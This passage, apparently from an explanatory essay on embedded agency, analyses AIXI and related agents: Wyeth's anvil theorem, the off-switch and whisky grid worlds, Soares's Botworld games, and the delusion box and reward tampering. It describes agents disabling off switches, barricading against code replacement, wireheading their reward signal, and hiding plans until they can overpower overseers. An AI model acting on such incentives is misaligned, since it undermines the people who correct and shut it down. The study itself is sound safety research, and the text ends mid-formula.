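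However, the robot also recovers after every harmless lesson, so the lessons all fit the hypothesis that disturbances wear off when the technician leaves. Evidence that an anvil does permanent damage must come from elsewhere, such as films of crushed machines that never work again. AIXI might not apply such films to its own processor, but the tampering connects the two by showing that the robot's actions depend on the condition of a particular box. If the robot concludes that crushing the box would probably leave it with zero reward forever, it has a strong reason to leave the anvil alone.

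A different program could also explain the data by simulating the processor and ignoring the robot's choices, because the processor's physics determines the motor signals whether or not anyone tampers with it. A robot that trusted this program would believe that its choices had no effect. Wyeth replies that AIXI's untampered actions are very hard to predict from physics, whereas a program that takes the recomputed choices as input predicts them exactly. If the simulation assigned 90% probability to each untampered action, its weight relative to the other program would fall by a factor of about 38,000 after 100 such actions. During tampering, however, the simulation predicts the actions better than the other program does.

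This reply is strongest for AIXI, which no program can simulate. A program could in principle simulate a computable agent perfectly. But a spectator program adds the same amount to the value of every option, so even a large weight on it would not change which option is best. A large weight could still lead an agent with noisy estimates to choose a worse option, because the real differences between options would be small by comparison.

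### Conditions on the tampering

The theorem's equation holds even if $f$ is uncomputable. But in that case $\mu_f$ might lie outside AIXI's hypothesis class, so AIXI is no longer guaranteed to predict accurately.

The theorem also requires that the corruption affect only the agent's actions, because the recomputing version relies on a complete record of its percepts and a correct calculation of $a^*$. The theorem doesn't cover an electrode that erases a memory or permanently changes how the processor evaluates its options, and an anvil would do both. The argument therefore requires the agent to foresee the damage as a loss of control over its actions, which may be enough to make it careful.

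The function $f$ cannot depend on what the agent would have done in some other situation. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested interference with this kind of dependence. Their agent could do a task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. If it chose to work in the real world, a supervisor first simulated its policy and blocked the real action if the simulated agent exploited the flaw. A method that searched directly for policies with high total reward learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. The environment $\mu_f$ includes the interference as part of an ordinary environment, but Langlois and Everitt point out that this can't be done in general when the interference responds to the whole policy.

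Visible actions help but are not essential, since the robot with the lamp learned from its rewards alone. If turning left and turning right led to identical percepts, the robot could not discover the device, but the device would not harm it either.

Wyeth's argument about the anvil is reliable only for a very good approximation of AIXI, because a weaker approximation might treat its own past mistakes as tampering.

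### The same lesson applies to an off switch

The best reason to prefer the accepting version is that a robot that learns to protect its choices from an anvil may also learn to protect them from its operator.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If the robot counts these interruptions as part of its task, it has a reason to stay inside. They instead override the robot's policy, so that the robot seems to have decided to stop by itself. They want it to learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. The accepting version of AIXI treats a changed action in much the same way.

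Langlois and Everitt tested both sides of this trade-off in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but its later actions are then often random, so it has trouble reaching its goal. After 100 million training steps, four learning methods produced these results:

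| Method | How it values future actions | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Assumes it will carry out the best action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Assumes it will carry out the action its policy picks | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Uses the action actually carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Compares the total rewards of whole policies | Yes | No |

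No method did well in both worlds. Agents that ignored interference left the switch alone but damaged themselves, while agents that accounted for it avoided the damage but tampered with the switch. Langlois and Everitt explain that an agent could get both right if its designer chose which interventions the agent should treat as part of the world. For AIXI, this would mean accepting the record after an operator's override and recomputing after any other fault, which requires a reliable way to distinguish overrides from faults.

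None of the four methods closely resembles AIXI, and the accepting version's indifference to overrides does not prove that this version is safe to interrupt. Orseau and Armstrong consider AIXI a poor candidate for their guarantee because it may explore too little to approach optimal behaviour in every environment. They proved the guarantee for a different uncomputable agent, which explores deliberately.

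### Pain, upgrades and other open points

Readers of Wyeth's proposal questioned the comparison with people who believed in souls. One commenter observed that those people also felt pain, so they had a reason to protect their bodies whatever they believed. Another pointed out that people who can't feel pain do the equivalent of dropping anvils on themselves, such as poking themselves in the eye for a laugh, jumping off roofs, or walking on an injured foot until it needs amputation.

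Wyeth agreed that a signal like pain seems wise, and noted that sensors can supply it without anyone defining AIXI's body. But he expects a sufficiently capable agent to protect itself without pain once it has learned from tampering, if engineers keep it safe until then. Hutter had made a similar point about robots in 2003. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop, which leaves it too little time to learn about charging. He concluded that an autonomous robot can't start from scratch, and pointed to the reflexes, internal rewards and protected childhoods that keep animals alive.

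Another commenter asked about improvements to the agent. An approximation of AIXI might predict the effects of losing computing power, but it would struggle to predict what a version of itself ten times as intelligent would do, especially if that version upgraded itself again. Wyeth accepted that improvements may be harder to understand than damage. Whether the recomputing version would seek more computing power remains an open question.

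Wyeth also concedes that this agent learns about its place in the world only by seeing interference affect its performance. It may be unable to conclude that it is part of the universe just from seeing that computers exist. It also seems unable to do anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer. He is unsure whether either limit matters in practice.

### Recomputing past choices in AIXItl and MC-AIXI

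Wyeth's theorem is about AIXI, and he says little about practical approximations. The conclusions here about AIXItl and MC-AIXI are inferences from their published algorithms.

Hutter's AIXItl is an accepting agent, because each policy program reads the actions that AIXItl took. A designer could make it recompute by giving the programs the sequence $a^*$ instead. The proofs could stay the same, since a valid program's claims must hold after every history, including a recomputed one. AIXItl is also nearly deterministic. Its time limit counts steps of computation, not seconds, so it makes the same choices on a slow computer as on a fast one. To make it fully deterministic, the designer would only have to choose a rule for breaking ties between claims and always substitute the same action when a program runs out of time.

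The computing time is harder to accept. With a million programs and 17 minutes per action, recomputing the first 100 choices would take about 28 hours. AIXItl could avoid this by saving its choices as it makes them, but they would be stored on the same hardware that the technician is tampering with.

If MC-AIXI searches twice from the same history, the second search may recommend a different action, because the planner in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* breaks ties at random, relies on random simulations and stops when its time is up. The agent would then mistake the difference for tampering. Step 3 of the proof also fails, because the percepts no longer determine a single choice.

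Saving the starting value of the random-number generator and the number of simulations for each decision would solve this, as long as the agent also rebuilt its context trees with the recomputed actions. In the Tiger problem, at 10.6 seconds per decision, replaying 25,000 decisions would take about three days. Saving the choices would take far less time but would have the same weakness as in AIXItl.

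With either method, MC-AIXI could probably learn to handle the lamp. The lamp and the robot's latest choice are both among the most recent bits of the history, so a context tree can learn what reward each combination brings. But context trees compare recent strings of bits and have no general rule about what disturbs a processor, so a thousand harmless experiences with electrodes would teach MC-AIXI almost nothing about an anvil it had never seen fall.

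## Effects of the agent's code and heat that it does not choose

The computer running an agent affects the world in ways the agent never selects as actions, because other machines can read its memory and its processor gives off heat. AIXI's framework leaves these effects out, although Hutter thinks that it covers "most, if not all environments". Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed two games that the framework doesn't cover, one about code and one about heat.

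### The Precommitment game

The game about code takes place in Botworld, a simulated world that Soares built with his colleague Benja Fallenstein. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released it in 2014 as a toy environment for studying self-modifying agents. Botworld is a grid of squares where robots move, carry items and build or dismantle other robots. Each robot has a simple computer made of numbered registers, or memory slots, which hold its program, its percepts and its next command. In each time step, the simulator carries out the robots' commands, empties their output registers and then runs their programs for a fixed number of ticks.

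Botworld has its own boundary, because its registers are not made of anything smaller. But a robot can break another robot's boundary by dismantling that robot or reading its registers. *Exploring Botworld*, a guide to the program, recommends using Botworld to work through such awkward cases with simple games.

In the Precommitment game, a robot named Rob (not the same robot as Rob B) starts in the left square with cargo worth 1 dollar. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right square with cargo worth 100 dollars and shields that Rob can't break in the time available. After five time steps, Rob's player scores the value of everything that robots hold in the left square.

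Omega will swap cargo with Rob, but only if it is certain that Rob will keep its side of the bargain. It can't simulate a program as large as AIXItl, so it looks for a fixed pattern in Rob's first eight registers. The test may turn away some honest traders, but it is meant never to accept a cheat. Registers 0, 1 and 2 hold the running program, the input and the output. The other five must contain the following:

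- Register 3 is empty.
- Register 4 holds the command to drop the first item of cargo.
- Register 5 holds a wait loop, which does nothing until the next time step and then runs register 6.
- Register 6 copies the command from register 4 into the output register and then runs register 7.
- Register 7 holds another wait loop, after which Rob may run any program it likes.

A winning game goes like this:

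| Time step | Rob's command | Omega's command | What Rob's program does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move right | Wait | Sets up the registers and enters the first wait loop |
| 2 | None | Inspect Rob | Leaves the loop, copies out the drop command and enters the second loop |
| 3 | Drop the 1-dollar cargo | Drop the 100-dollar cargo | Leaves the loop and runs a program of its own |
| 4 | Pick up the 100-dollar cargo | Pick up the 1-dollar cargo | Prepares to go home |
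| 5 | Move left | None | The game ends with a score of 100 dollars |

*Exploring Botworld* includes a short hand-written program that wins. The rules are built into that program, so Soares asked whether a general learner could discover them and win.

### Why AIXItl never wins

To run AIXItl on Rob, a programmer connects percepts to the input register and actions to the output register. The reward is the value of the cargo in the left square if Rob is there at the end, and zero otherwise. The game repeats as often as AIXItl needs, and Rob's memory carries over from one game to the next.

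AIXItl can move right in step 1, but everything else it can do is in the second column of the table. It can't do what is in the last column, because no action rewrites the registers. When Omega looks at Rob in step 2, Rob is still running AIXItl instead of a wait loop. Raising the limits on length and time gives AIXItl more programs to search, and more training changes which of them it follows, but neither puts the required pattern into registers 3 to 7, so Rob can't win even by accident. AIXI itself would fail in the same way in an uncomputable version of Botworld.

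AIXItl's policy programs could include the hand-written program that wins. AIXItl would then run that program on its auxiliary tape and copy its commands (move right, wait, drop the cargo) one by one. Omega would still refuse, because the program's registers would exist only as data inside AIXItl.

Rob loses even with a perfect prediction of Omega's behavior. Rob may inspect Omega's code, so one of the policy programs could make such a prediction. It would correctly calculate that no sequence of actions earns 100 dollars and that the best plan is to stay at home with 1 dollar. This failure differs from the anvil problem, which is about what an agent can learn.

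### The HeatingUp game

Few real traders demand a particular pattern in someone's memory. The HeatingUp game removes that demand. Rob may cooperate or exploit, and Omega may cooperate or defect, with these payoffs:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rob cooperates** | 2 for each | 1 for each |
| **Rob exploits** | 3 for Rob, 0 for Omega | 1 for each |

Rob can exploit only after a long calculation, which heats its processor. Omega can measure the temperature and will defect if and only if Rob heats up. Rob should therefore cooperate without calculating for long, which earns 2 per round.

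AIXItl can't suspend its search for a round, because in every cycle it runs all its policy programs before it acts. The search heats the processor whether AIXItl then chooses to cooperate or exploit, so Omega always defects and Rob gets 1 point. After 100 rounds AIXItl has 100 points, while a one-line program that always cooperates has 200. AIXItl would correctly learn from experience that both actions give 1 point.

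MC-AIXI would do no better on Omega's register test, since its code also outputs only an action's number. Its heat depends on how many simulations it runs per decision. It might be cool enough to pass at 250 simulations but too hot at 25,000. The designer sets that number, and the planner does not evaluate changes to it.

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) replaced Omega, a suspicious opponent, with a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize, for a reward of 1. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires reversing a hash, a calculation that is easy to do but extremely slow to undo. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot, and the reward is then 0 whatever the agent does.

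### The optimality theorem inside the world

Soares took AIXItl's optimality to mean that it is superior to any other algorithm with the same limits on time and length. Theorem 14 guarantees less, because it compares programs by their provably valid claims about reward, not by the reward they receive. The winning hand-written program can qualify for the comparison by claiming a reward of 0 in every cycle. The theorem then guarantees only that AIXItl's claim is at least 0, which doesn't help Rob.

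The games are therefore consistent with the theorem, but they show that it can't be extended to machines inside the world, where a program within AIXItl's limits can earn 100 dollars while AIXItl earns 1.

Defenders of AIXI can answer that nobody intends to build it and that it serves as a standard for measuring other agents. The standard in question is the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which adds up an agent's rewards over all environments, with more weight on simpler ones:

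$$\mathrm{LH}(A)\;=\;\sum_{M}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,R_M(A)$$

Here $\langle M\rangle$ is the length of environment program $M$ in bits, and $R_M(A)$ is the total reward that agent $A$ collects in it. Soares points out that no choice of $M$ can represent the box with the thermometer. In the game, an agent that outputs P at once earns 1, and an agent that outputs P after searching a million programs earns 0. But $M$ receives only the letter P from either agent, so it must give both the same reward. Because the measure has the Cartesian boundary built in, it can't detect what goes wrong when the boundary is false.

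A reader of Soares's report suggested including a heat sensor among the agent's observations. AIXItl could then learn that it is hot and that it gets less reward when hot, but it still couldn't compute less. To cool itself, it would need an action that affects its temperature. An AIXItl on wheels might learn to drive into a cold store before each round, because it controls driving through its output channel.

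### Games aimed at one agent

For any program, someone can invent a world in which it does badly, so an Omega that paid everyone except AIXItl would prove nothing about AIXItl's intelligence. Soares accepted this but replied that his Omega doesn't single out AIXItl, since it trades with any robot that arranges its registers correctly. An earlier sketch of the game was closer to being unfair, because the other robot handed over its prize only if Rob had turned itself into the smallest possible program that never acts.

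Readers also complained that the comparison with the hand-written program was unfair, because its programmer knew the rules and AIXItl had to discover them. This is a valid objection to any suggestion that some other general learner would win, since Soares didn't produce one. But his case against AIXItl still holds, because AIXItl loses even after it has learned the rules.

One critic added that people would do no better, since nobody can will her brain to become a fixed list of commands or to stop giving off heat. Soares answered that human weakness is no reason to accept the same weakness in an ideal agent. Another reader disputed that people are so helpless, saying that a person who had to keep her brain cool could sit in a bath of ice water or take a drug that slowed her thinking in a way others could check.

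The heat game is harder to dismiss as a trick than the register game, since every computer gives off heat, which a thermometer can measure whatever code is running. It is less clear how often this matters. When they released Botworld, Soares and Fallenstein thought that waste heat would usually be too unpredictable for an AI to gain anything by controlling its pattern, and that the AI would mainly have to make sure the heat did no harm.

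### Connecting the output to the code

If the problem is that Rob's actions can't reach its registers, a programmer could connect the output channel to them. Soares objected that the result would no longer be AIXItl. Another reader disagreed, arguing that every robot running AIXItl needs a component to translate its output bits into movements, and that the mathematics doesn't specify how. A badly designed translator that could never produce "move right" would make any agent fail, however intelligent, so a translator that can't write to the registers may be just another bad design.

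The wired-up machine runs AIXItl when it makes its first choice. After that, it runs whatever program it has written into its registers, and the theorems about AIXItl don't cover that program. Soares noted that the new program might not have a model of its environment.

AIXItl would also choose poorly, since its value formula gives a policy program credit for all its later actions, including those it could never take because its first action had erased the machine. The wiring that gives Rob the ability to win also gives it a new way to destroy itself. Even the reader who defended the wiring expected such a robot to destroy itself by experimenting before it learned to play the game.

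### A virtual AIXItl with a backup

A more careful proposal keeps AIXItl away from the hardware. A supervising program runs it as a virtual machine in four steps:

1. Give AIXItl a full description of Rob's current state as its percept.
2. Read AIXItl's action, which is a new program for Rob.
3. Save a backup of the current state in a register that isn't running.
4. Replace everything except the backup with the new program and run it.

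Three precautions keep the new program from wrecking the robot. The program must be written in a language in which every program eventually finishes, it cannot access the backup, and it always ends with an instruction to reload it. AIXItl then resumes with its memory intact and receives its next percept. From AIXItl's perspective, it has designed a robot, observed the result and been asked for another design.

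Reloading a backup can work in the Precommitment game. Omega reads only the first eight registers, so the backup can be stored in a later one, and the instruction to reload it can come after Rob has returned home. The programming language would need an exception for the wait loops, which finish only because the next time step empties the output register. AIXItl could then discover the winning program by trial and error, since each design would now be an ordinary action followed by an ordinary reward.

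The same arrangement could also reduce heat. AIXItl might do its thinking in the first of 100 rounds, then install a one-line program that cooperates in the other 99. While that program runs, AIXItl is only stored data and produces no heat. Rob would earn 1 + 99 × 2 = 199 points, almost as many as with a program that never thinks.

The proposal therefore refutes the claim that a machine running AIXItl cannot rewrite its code, but it moves the boundary rather than removing it. AIXItl now controls nearly everything in the robot except the supervisor and the backup, and it assumes it will always return after each trial. An Omega that insisted on an empty backup register would beat it. The reader who proposed this saw the problem and suggested letting AIXItl choose where to store the backup, for example on a separate hard drive, with an automatic check that every new program includes a way to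 restore the backup. He also conceded that the environment could interfere with the backup and that AIXItl still wouldn't understand that it might die.

### Staying hot on purpose

Another reader proposed a bolder strategy for the heat game, in which Rob does heavy calculations in every round but still cooperates in most of them. Omega could then learn nothing about Rob's next move from Rob's temperature, and would have to decide whether to keep defecting to its own detriment.

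The payoffs show how far Rob could push this. If Rob exploits in a fraction $q$ of the rounds, an Omega that always cooperates earns $2(1-q)$ per round on average, and an Omega that always defects earns 1. Cooperation pays Omega better as long as $q$ is below one half. Rob then earns

$$2(1-q)+3q \;=\; 2+q$$

which at $q = 0.4$ is 2.4 points per round, more than a cool and honest Rob would get. AIXItl is hot all the time anyway, so it would only have to learn how much exploitation Omega tolerates, and that depends on its actions.

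The strategy works only against an Omega that changes its policy when that policy lowers its own payoff. The Omega that Soares specified defects whenever Rob is hot, so a permanently hot Rob earns 1 per round forever. Rob also can't bargain with the box with the thermometer. Even an adaptable Omega might keep defecting for a while to force Rob to play openly.

### Recognising its own machine

None of these repairs requires Rob to know that the machine in the left square is its own. Rob B maintains that AIXItl lacks the right kind of self-modelling to know this. One of Soares's readers thought AIXItl could find out by observation. Some programs in the universal mixture simulate a robot that receives the same inputs as AIXI and behaves almost exactly like it. If the room contains such a robot and a mirror to see it in, those programs should predict well and gain weight.

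A critic replied that imitating AIXI "almost exactly" takes a longer program as the history grows, because a longer history requires a closer imitation. A perfect imitation is impossible because, as Meulemans and colleagues explain, a world that contains AIXI lies outside AIXI's hypothesis class. AIXItl avoids this obstacle because it is computable, so the universal mixture includes worlds that contain an exact copy of it.

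Soares raises a different difficulty for bounded agents. A predictor that considers only worlds needing at most $t$ steps per turn must use more than $t$ steps to consider them all. Any world that contains the predictor therefore exceeds the limit, so the predictor assigns zero probability to its own existence. Soares names AIXItl as an example, but the argument applies to Hutter's bounded mixture. AIXItl instead limits the time its policy programs can take, so none of them could simulate all of AIXItl step by step within a cycle. They wouldn't need to do so to predict that Omega will reject AIXItl's registers.

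A third reader described the programs AIXI would have to believe in to rewrite itself sensibly. In these programs, the world stops responding to AIXI's actions at a certain time and responds to a "successor" instead, so AIXI can influence later events only by shaping the successor before the handover. Such programs are in the mixture, but until the first rewrite they predict the same percepts as programs without a handover, so experience can't favour them.

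The outcome of this dispute makes no difference for Rob as Soares built it, because even if Rob recognised its own machine, it could still act only through its output register. The outcome matters a great deal once the output is wired to the code, because Rob may not get to make a second rewrite. With a backup, Rob can try many successors and learn from each. But it can't learn by trial what happens when the backup is lost, because no AIXItl would be left to receive the next percept.

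## The delusion box and control of the reward signal

Rob loses Soares's games because its actions can't change its own registers. An agent can also go wrong because its actions can affect more than its designer intended, including the sensor that reports its reward. Wireheading means gaining reward by controlling the reward signal instead of doing the intended task. The word goes back to a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains.

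Ring and Orseau modelled wireheading with the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own percepts. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) considers the box a precise analogy to the rats in wireheading experiments for agents that learn from reward, and a natural way to extend the idea to agents with no reward signal.

### How the box works

Suppose a robot sorts parcels, and a camera above the bins determines its reward. Ring and Orseau would call the parcels, bins and camera the *inner environment*. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the robot, and everything the robot perceives, including the reward, passes through the box.

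Each action therefore has two parts, $a_t=\langle d_t,a^e_t\rangle$. The part $a^e_t$ moves the robot's arm, and $d_t$ is a program for the box. If the inner environment produces the observation $o^e_t$, which here includes the reward, the robot receives

$$o_t \;=\; d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The robot has to learn from experience that its actions have two parts.

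Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $P(DB)$ be the probability the robot gives to the existence of the box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects from honest sorting if the box exists. Programming the box to report a constant reward of 1 earns 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. Honest sorting earns $\bar r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. The average values per step therefore satisfy

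$$v_{\text{box}}\;\ge\;P(DB),\qquad v_{\text{honest}}\;\le\;P(DB)\,\bar r+\bigl(1-P(DB)\bigr)\;=\;1-P(DB)(1-\bar r)$$

The robot is sure to use the box once the lower bound for the box exceeds the upper bound for honest work. Collecting the terms in $P(DB)$ gives

$$P(DB)\;>\;\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is about 0.67 for $\bar r=0.5$ and about 0.91 for $\bar r=0.9$, so a robot that gets more reward without controlling the reward signal needs more evidence before it switches.

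Ring and Orseau say the agent uses the box "no later than" this point, and it may well do so earlier. Their bound assumes honest work would earn a perfect score in a world without the box. If honest work earns $\bar r$ with or without the box, the threshold falls to $\bar r$. It falls much further if the robot can try the box for one step and go back to sorting when nothing happens. The last column of this table assumes the robot loses the reward for one step out of 100 when an attempt fails.

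| Honest reward $\bar r$ | Ring and Orseau's bound | Same honest reward with or without a box | Same, with a one-step trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

Ring and Orseau assume without proof that exploration raises $P(DB)$ high enough for their argument to hold. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because most of the arguments are not full proofs.

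### Agents that pursue something other than reward

Some agents that have no reward signal also use the box. Ring and Orseau's goal seeker receives a utility of 1 when its observations first match a goal, and this utility halves in value with each step of delay. If the shortest matching sequence of observations has length $|o^+|$ and reaching the goal without the box takes $l$ steps, the agent uses the box once $P(DB)>2^{|o^+|-l}$, if not sooner. With a sequence of three observations and six steps to reach the goal without the box, any probability above 1/8 is enough.

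A prediction seeker scores a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. It can program the delusion box to show the same image forever and never make another mistake. Both of these agents replace their observations of the world, so they can no longer observe it. The reward learner only has to overwrite one number, its reward, and can still observe everything else, which makes it more capable than the other two.

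Only the knowledge seeker avoids constant use of the box. Its utility rises as it receives observations that rule out possible environments. It learns little from a program that it wrote for the box, but the inner environment can still produce observations it didn't predict. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI.

That recommendation has a practical weakness. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) tested three kinds of knowledge seeker in a small grid world. Two, which seek unpredictable percepts, fixated on a source of random noise and did not explore. The third, which seeks information about which environment it is in, explored normally. Even a successful knowledge seeker would sort parcels only as long as it learned something from them.

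### When the agent can lose its code

So far, the agent has risked nothing by using the box. In a second model, Ring and Orseau store the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast device outside the environment runs whatever code is stored there. Each observation includes the current code, and with each action the agent can propose a new version.

The value formula takes later actions from the code that the environment returns, so the model no longer assumes a fixed policy. It still assumes that the agent's computation happens outside the environment, because nothing can damage the device or slow it down.

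Ring and Orseau compare the mortal reward learner with a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 in every step in which its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that the two behave identically under these conditions:

- Each agent knows its true environment from the start.
- The only possible replacement for the original code is a "simpleton" program, which always takes the same action and sets the box to report 0.
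- The box can change the reward while passing on all other information, including what the honest reward would have been.

An intact agent then programs the box to report 1 at every step, and a replaced agent gets 0, so the total reward equals the number of steps the agent survives. This result depends on how the simpleton, the program that replaces the agent, sets the box. If it left the box set to 1, the rewards would continue and the agent would have no reason to resist the change.

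Once the box reports a constant 1, the robot's arm no longer affects its reward, so the robot can defend itself without losing reward. If each step carries a 1% risk that a technician replaces the code, the robot's expected total over 100 steps is about 63 points. If barricading the door removes that risk, the total rises to 100.

A concern for survival can also make an agent too cautious. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that erases the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restores the code. After enough erasures, the agent never takes action 0 again, even if the action has become harmless.

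The other agents face different conflicts. A goal seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. A prediction seeker needs to observe the world to survive, but observing it exposes the agent to prediction errors. A knowledge seeker also tries to survive, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a broader version of the argument without the simpleton. An agent that maximises all its future reward has a reason to prevent people from switching it off or stopping it from tampering with its reward signal. If it might be able to tamper later, it also has a reason to behave well and hide its plans until it can succeed. This version replaces Ring and Orseau's special conditions with the assumption that the agent could eventually overpower the people in charge.

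### True beliefs and the wrong target

The delusion box problem can arise without any mistaken belief, unlike the anvil problem, which depends on a robot's mistaken belief that its rewards will continue. The box is part of the environment, and a program in the universal mixture can describe it exactly. If the robot knew the true environment, $P(DB)$ would be 1, which exceeds the threshold for any $\bar r$ below 1.

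More evidence therefore has opposite effects in the two cases. The uninformed robot beside the anvil chose better after watching two films of crushed machines, whereas the parcel robot chooses worse, from its designer's point of view, as it learns more about the box.

The incentive to wirehead comes from the reward-as-input assumption, and an agent can have this incentive with or without a Cartesian boundary. Suppose the parcel robot keeps its boundary, but its designer replaces the reward with a utility function that counts parcels in the right bins. Reprogramming the box moves no parcels, so the robot has no reason to do it. If the robot instead correctly models itself as a machine in a warehouse but still maximises the number it receives, it will use the box.

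The same incentive applies to AIXItl and MC-AIXI. In AIXItl, a policy program that sets the box to 1 can output a higher valid estimate of its reward than one that earns reward without the box. MC-AIXI's planner would assign a higher value to simulated futures in which the box is set to 1. This incentive does not guarantee that either algorithm would find the box.

The agent-environment boundary affects what AIXI would tamper with. AIXI treats everything that happens before a percept arrives as part of the world, so it can plan to alter the camera, the cable or the person who presses the reward button. Demski and Garrabrant consider building the button into the agent as a sealed component that issues rewards. This doesn't help, because an agent told to get a high output from that component would have a reason to hack it too.

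By contrast, AIXI expects no benefit from altering the circuits that add up its rewards, because in its equation the addition is always correct. Both problems could still occur in one accident, if a robot that places no special value on its processor opens its own casing to reach the reward cable and cuts through the processor on the way.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) counts reward tampering among the problems of embedded agents, because people often regard the reward process as part of the agent. For the parcel robot, whether this applies depends mostly on where one draws the agent's boundary. Tampering with the camera crosses that boundary if the camera is part of the robot, but is an ordinary action if the camera is part of the warehouse.

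### The blue tile

The wireheading demonstration in AIXIjs, Aslanides's browser software, takes place on a square grid with walls and a dispenser that looks like an empty tile. The dispenser gives a large reward with a fixed probability when the agent stands on it, and the agent can recognise it only by receiving that reward. The agent receives a small penalty for moving and a larger one for walking into a wall. One blue tile changes the agent's sensors so that every later percept contains a reward of about $10^{16}$, the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely.

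At first the agent searched for the dispenser. When the blue tile came within its planning horizon of six steps, it went straight to the tile instead. After that, every action gave the same enormous reward, and the agent stopped doing anything useful.

The agent used ρUCT, the planner from MC-AIXI, but a much simpler world model. Aslanides judged that context trees would learn the grid too slowly for a practical demonstration. The usual model contains one hypothesis for each possible dispenser location, and the agent knows the rest of the maze from the start. The experiment therefore tests what a planner chooses when its model already includes the tile. An MC-AIXI agent with context trees would first have to discover what the tile does.

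The size of the reward also makes the choice easy. With AIXIjs's default of 600 simulations per decision, a single simulated visit to the tile adds more than $10^{13}$ to the average reward of the action that led there. Ring and Orseau's robot, by contrast, would have to distinguish a reward of 1 from an average of perhaps 0.9 earned without the delusion box. Aslanides describes wireheading as almost by definition the most rational choice for a reward-maximising agent.

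### Six routes to the same reward

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) extended this demonstration in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. They diagrammed everything between the state of the world and the agent's reward and marked each point where an action could interfere, which gave them six routes for interference.

| What the agent changes | Example for the parcel robot | When it raises the reward | Tested in AIXIjs? |
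|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrites the number | Always | Yes |
| Reward function | Makes every state of the bins score 1 | Always | Yes |
| Observation signal | Replaces the images with pictures of sorted parcels | If the reward depends on observations | Yes |
| Observation function | Rewrites the software that produces the images | If the reward depends on observations | Yes |
| Belief | Edits its stored estimate of where the parcels are | If the reward depends on beliefs | No |
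| Belief-update rule | Reads every image as evidence of sorted parcels | If the reward depends on beliefs | No |

Majha and her co-authors used the existing demonstration for the first route they tested and made a new version of the blue tile for each of the others. One version made every state yield the maximum reward, and another surrounded the agent with images of dispensers wherever it went. The grids were 7 to 20 tiles on each side. Agents with limited computing power sometimes failed to use the tile, but they consistently used it when their planning horizon was long enough. The results are demonstrations without success rates, so readers can't tell from them whether some routes are harder to find than others.

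In AIXIjs, the blue tile replaces a subroutine of the environment, while the planner and its world model stay outside the grid, where no tile can reach them. The agents therefore took the tile with their Cartesian boundary largely intact. This supports a narrower conclusion than that of Majha and colleagues, who call the agents "partially embedded" and attribute wireheading to the embedding.

Editing beliefs would actually breach the boundary, because the world would then change the agent's memory other than through a percept. Majha and colleagues leave open whether an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability would have any reason to edit them.

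They also formally define vulnerability to wireheading. An agent is *dualistic* if its actions can affect only the state of the world, not its own reward, observation or belief machinery. A partially embedded agent is *wirehead-vulnerable* if the set of policies open to it differs from that of a dualistic agent in every environment where such differences are possible. They admit that the definition could count some welcome behaviour as wireheading, such as an agent repairing a mistake in its own observation software.

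Wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its reward signal, is different from exploiting a badly written reward function. As an example of the latter, Majha and colleagues describe a program that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle one spot and collect the same bonus repeatedly. The scoring worked as designed. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes the same distinction and points out that the remedies differ. A better reward function would fix the boat race, but it would not stop a robot that can overwrite its score from doing so.

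### Judging the future by present goals

Some remedies change how the agent values a plan. A reward learner values a plan by the rewards it expects to receive, including any that arrive after it has altered the reward function. Daniel Dewey instead proposed an agent that applies its present utility function to the future it predicts.

Everitt and colleagues use a grid in which the reward equals the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. Suppose the agent could rewrite this rule so that rocks add to the reward, and then deliver three rocks. A reward learner would value this plan at 3, whereas an agent that applies the present rule would value it at −3 and leave the rule unchanged.

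This protects the rule but not the information that goes into it. The agent could still point its camera at a picture of diamonds, and the unaltered rule would score the picture highly. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, equivalent to the delusion box, and conclude that a designer needs one remedy for tampering with the rule and another for tampering with its input. Demski and Garrabrant describe another gap, in which an agent that learns its utility function from people could give them a drug that makes them easier to satisfy.

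### Hibbard's utility over a world model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) addresses the delusion box with an example about Hibbard's dogs. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is content. He cares about the dogs in his model of the world, and he would avoid anything that made the model less accurate.

His agent works in two steps. It first finds the single most probable program $q_0$ that explains its history $h$. It then defines utility in terms of that program's internal states. Since the history may not determine those states, the agent averages over every possible sequence $z$ of them:

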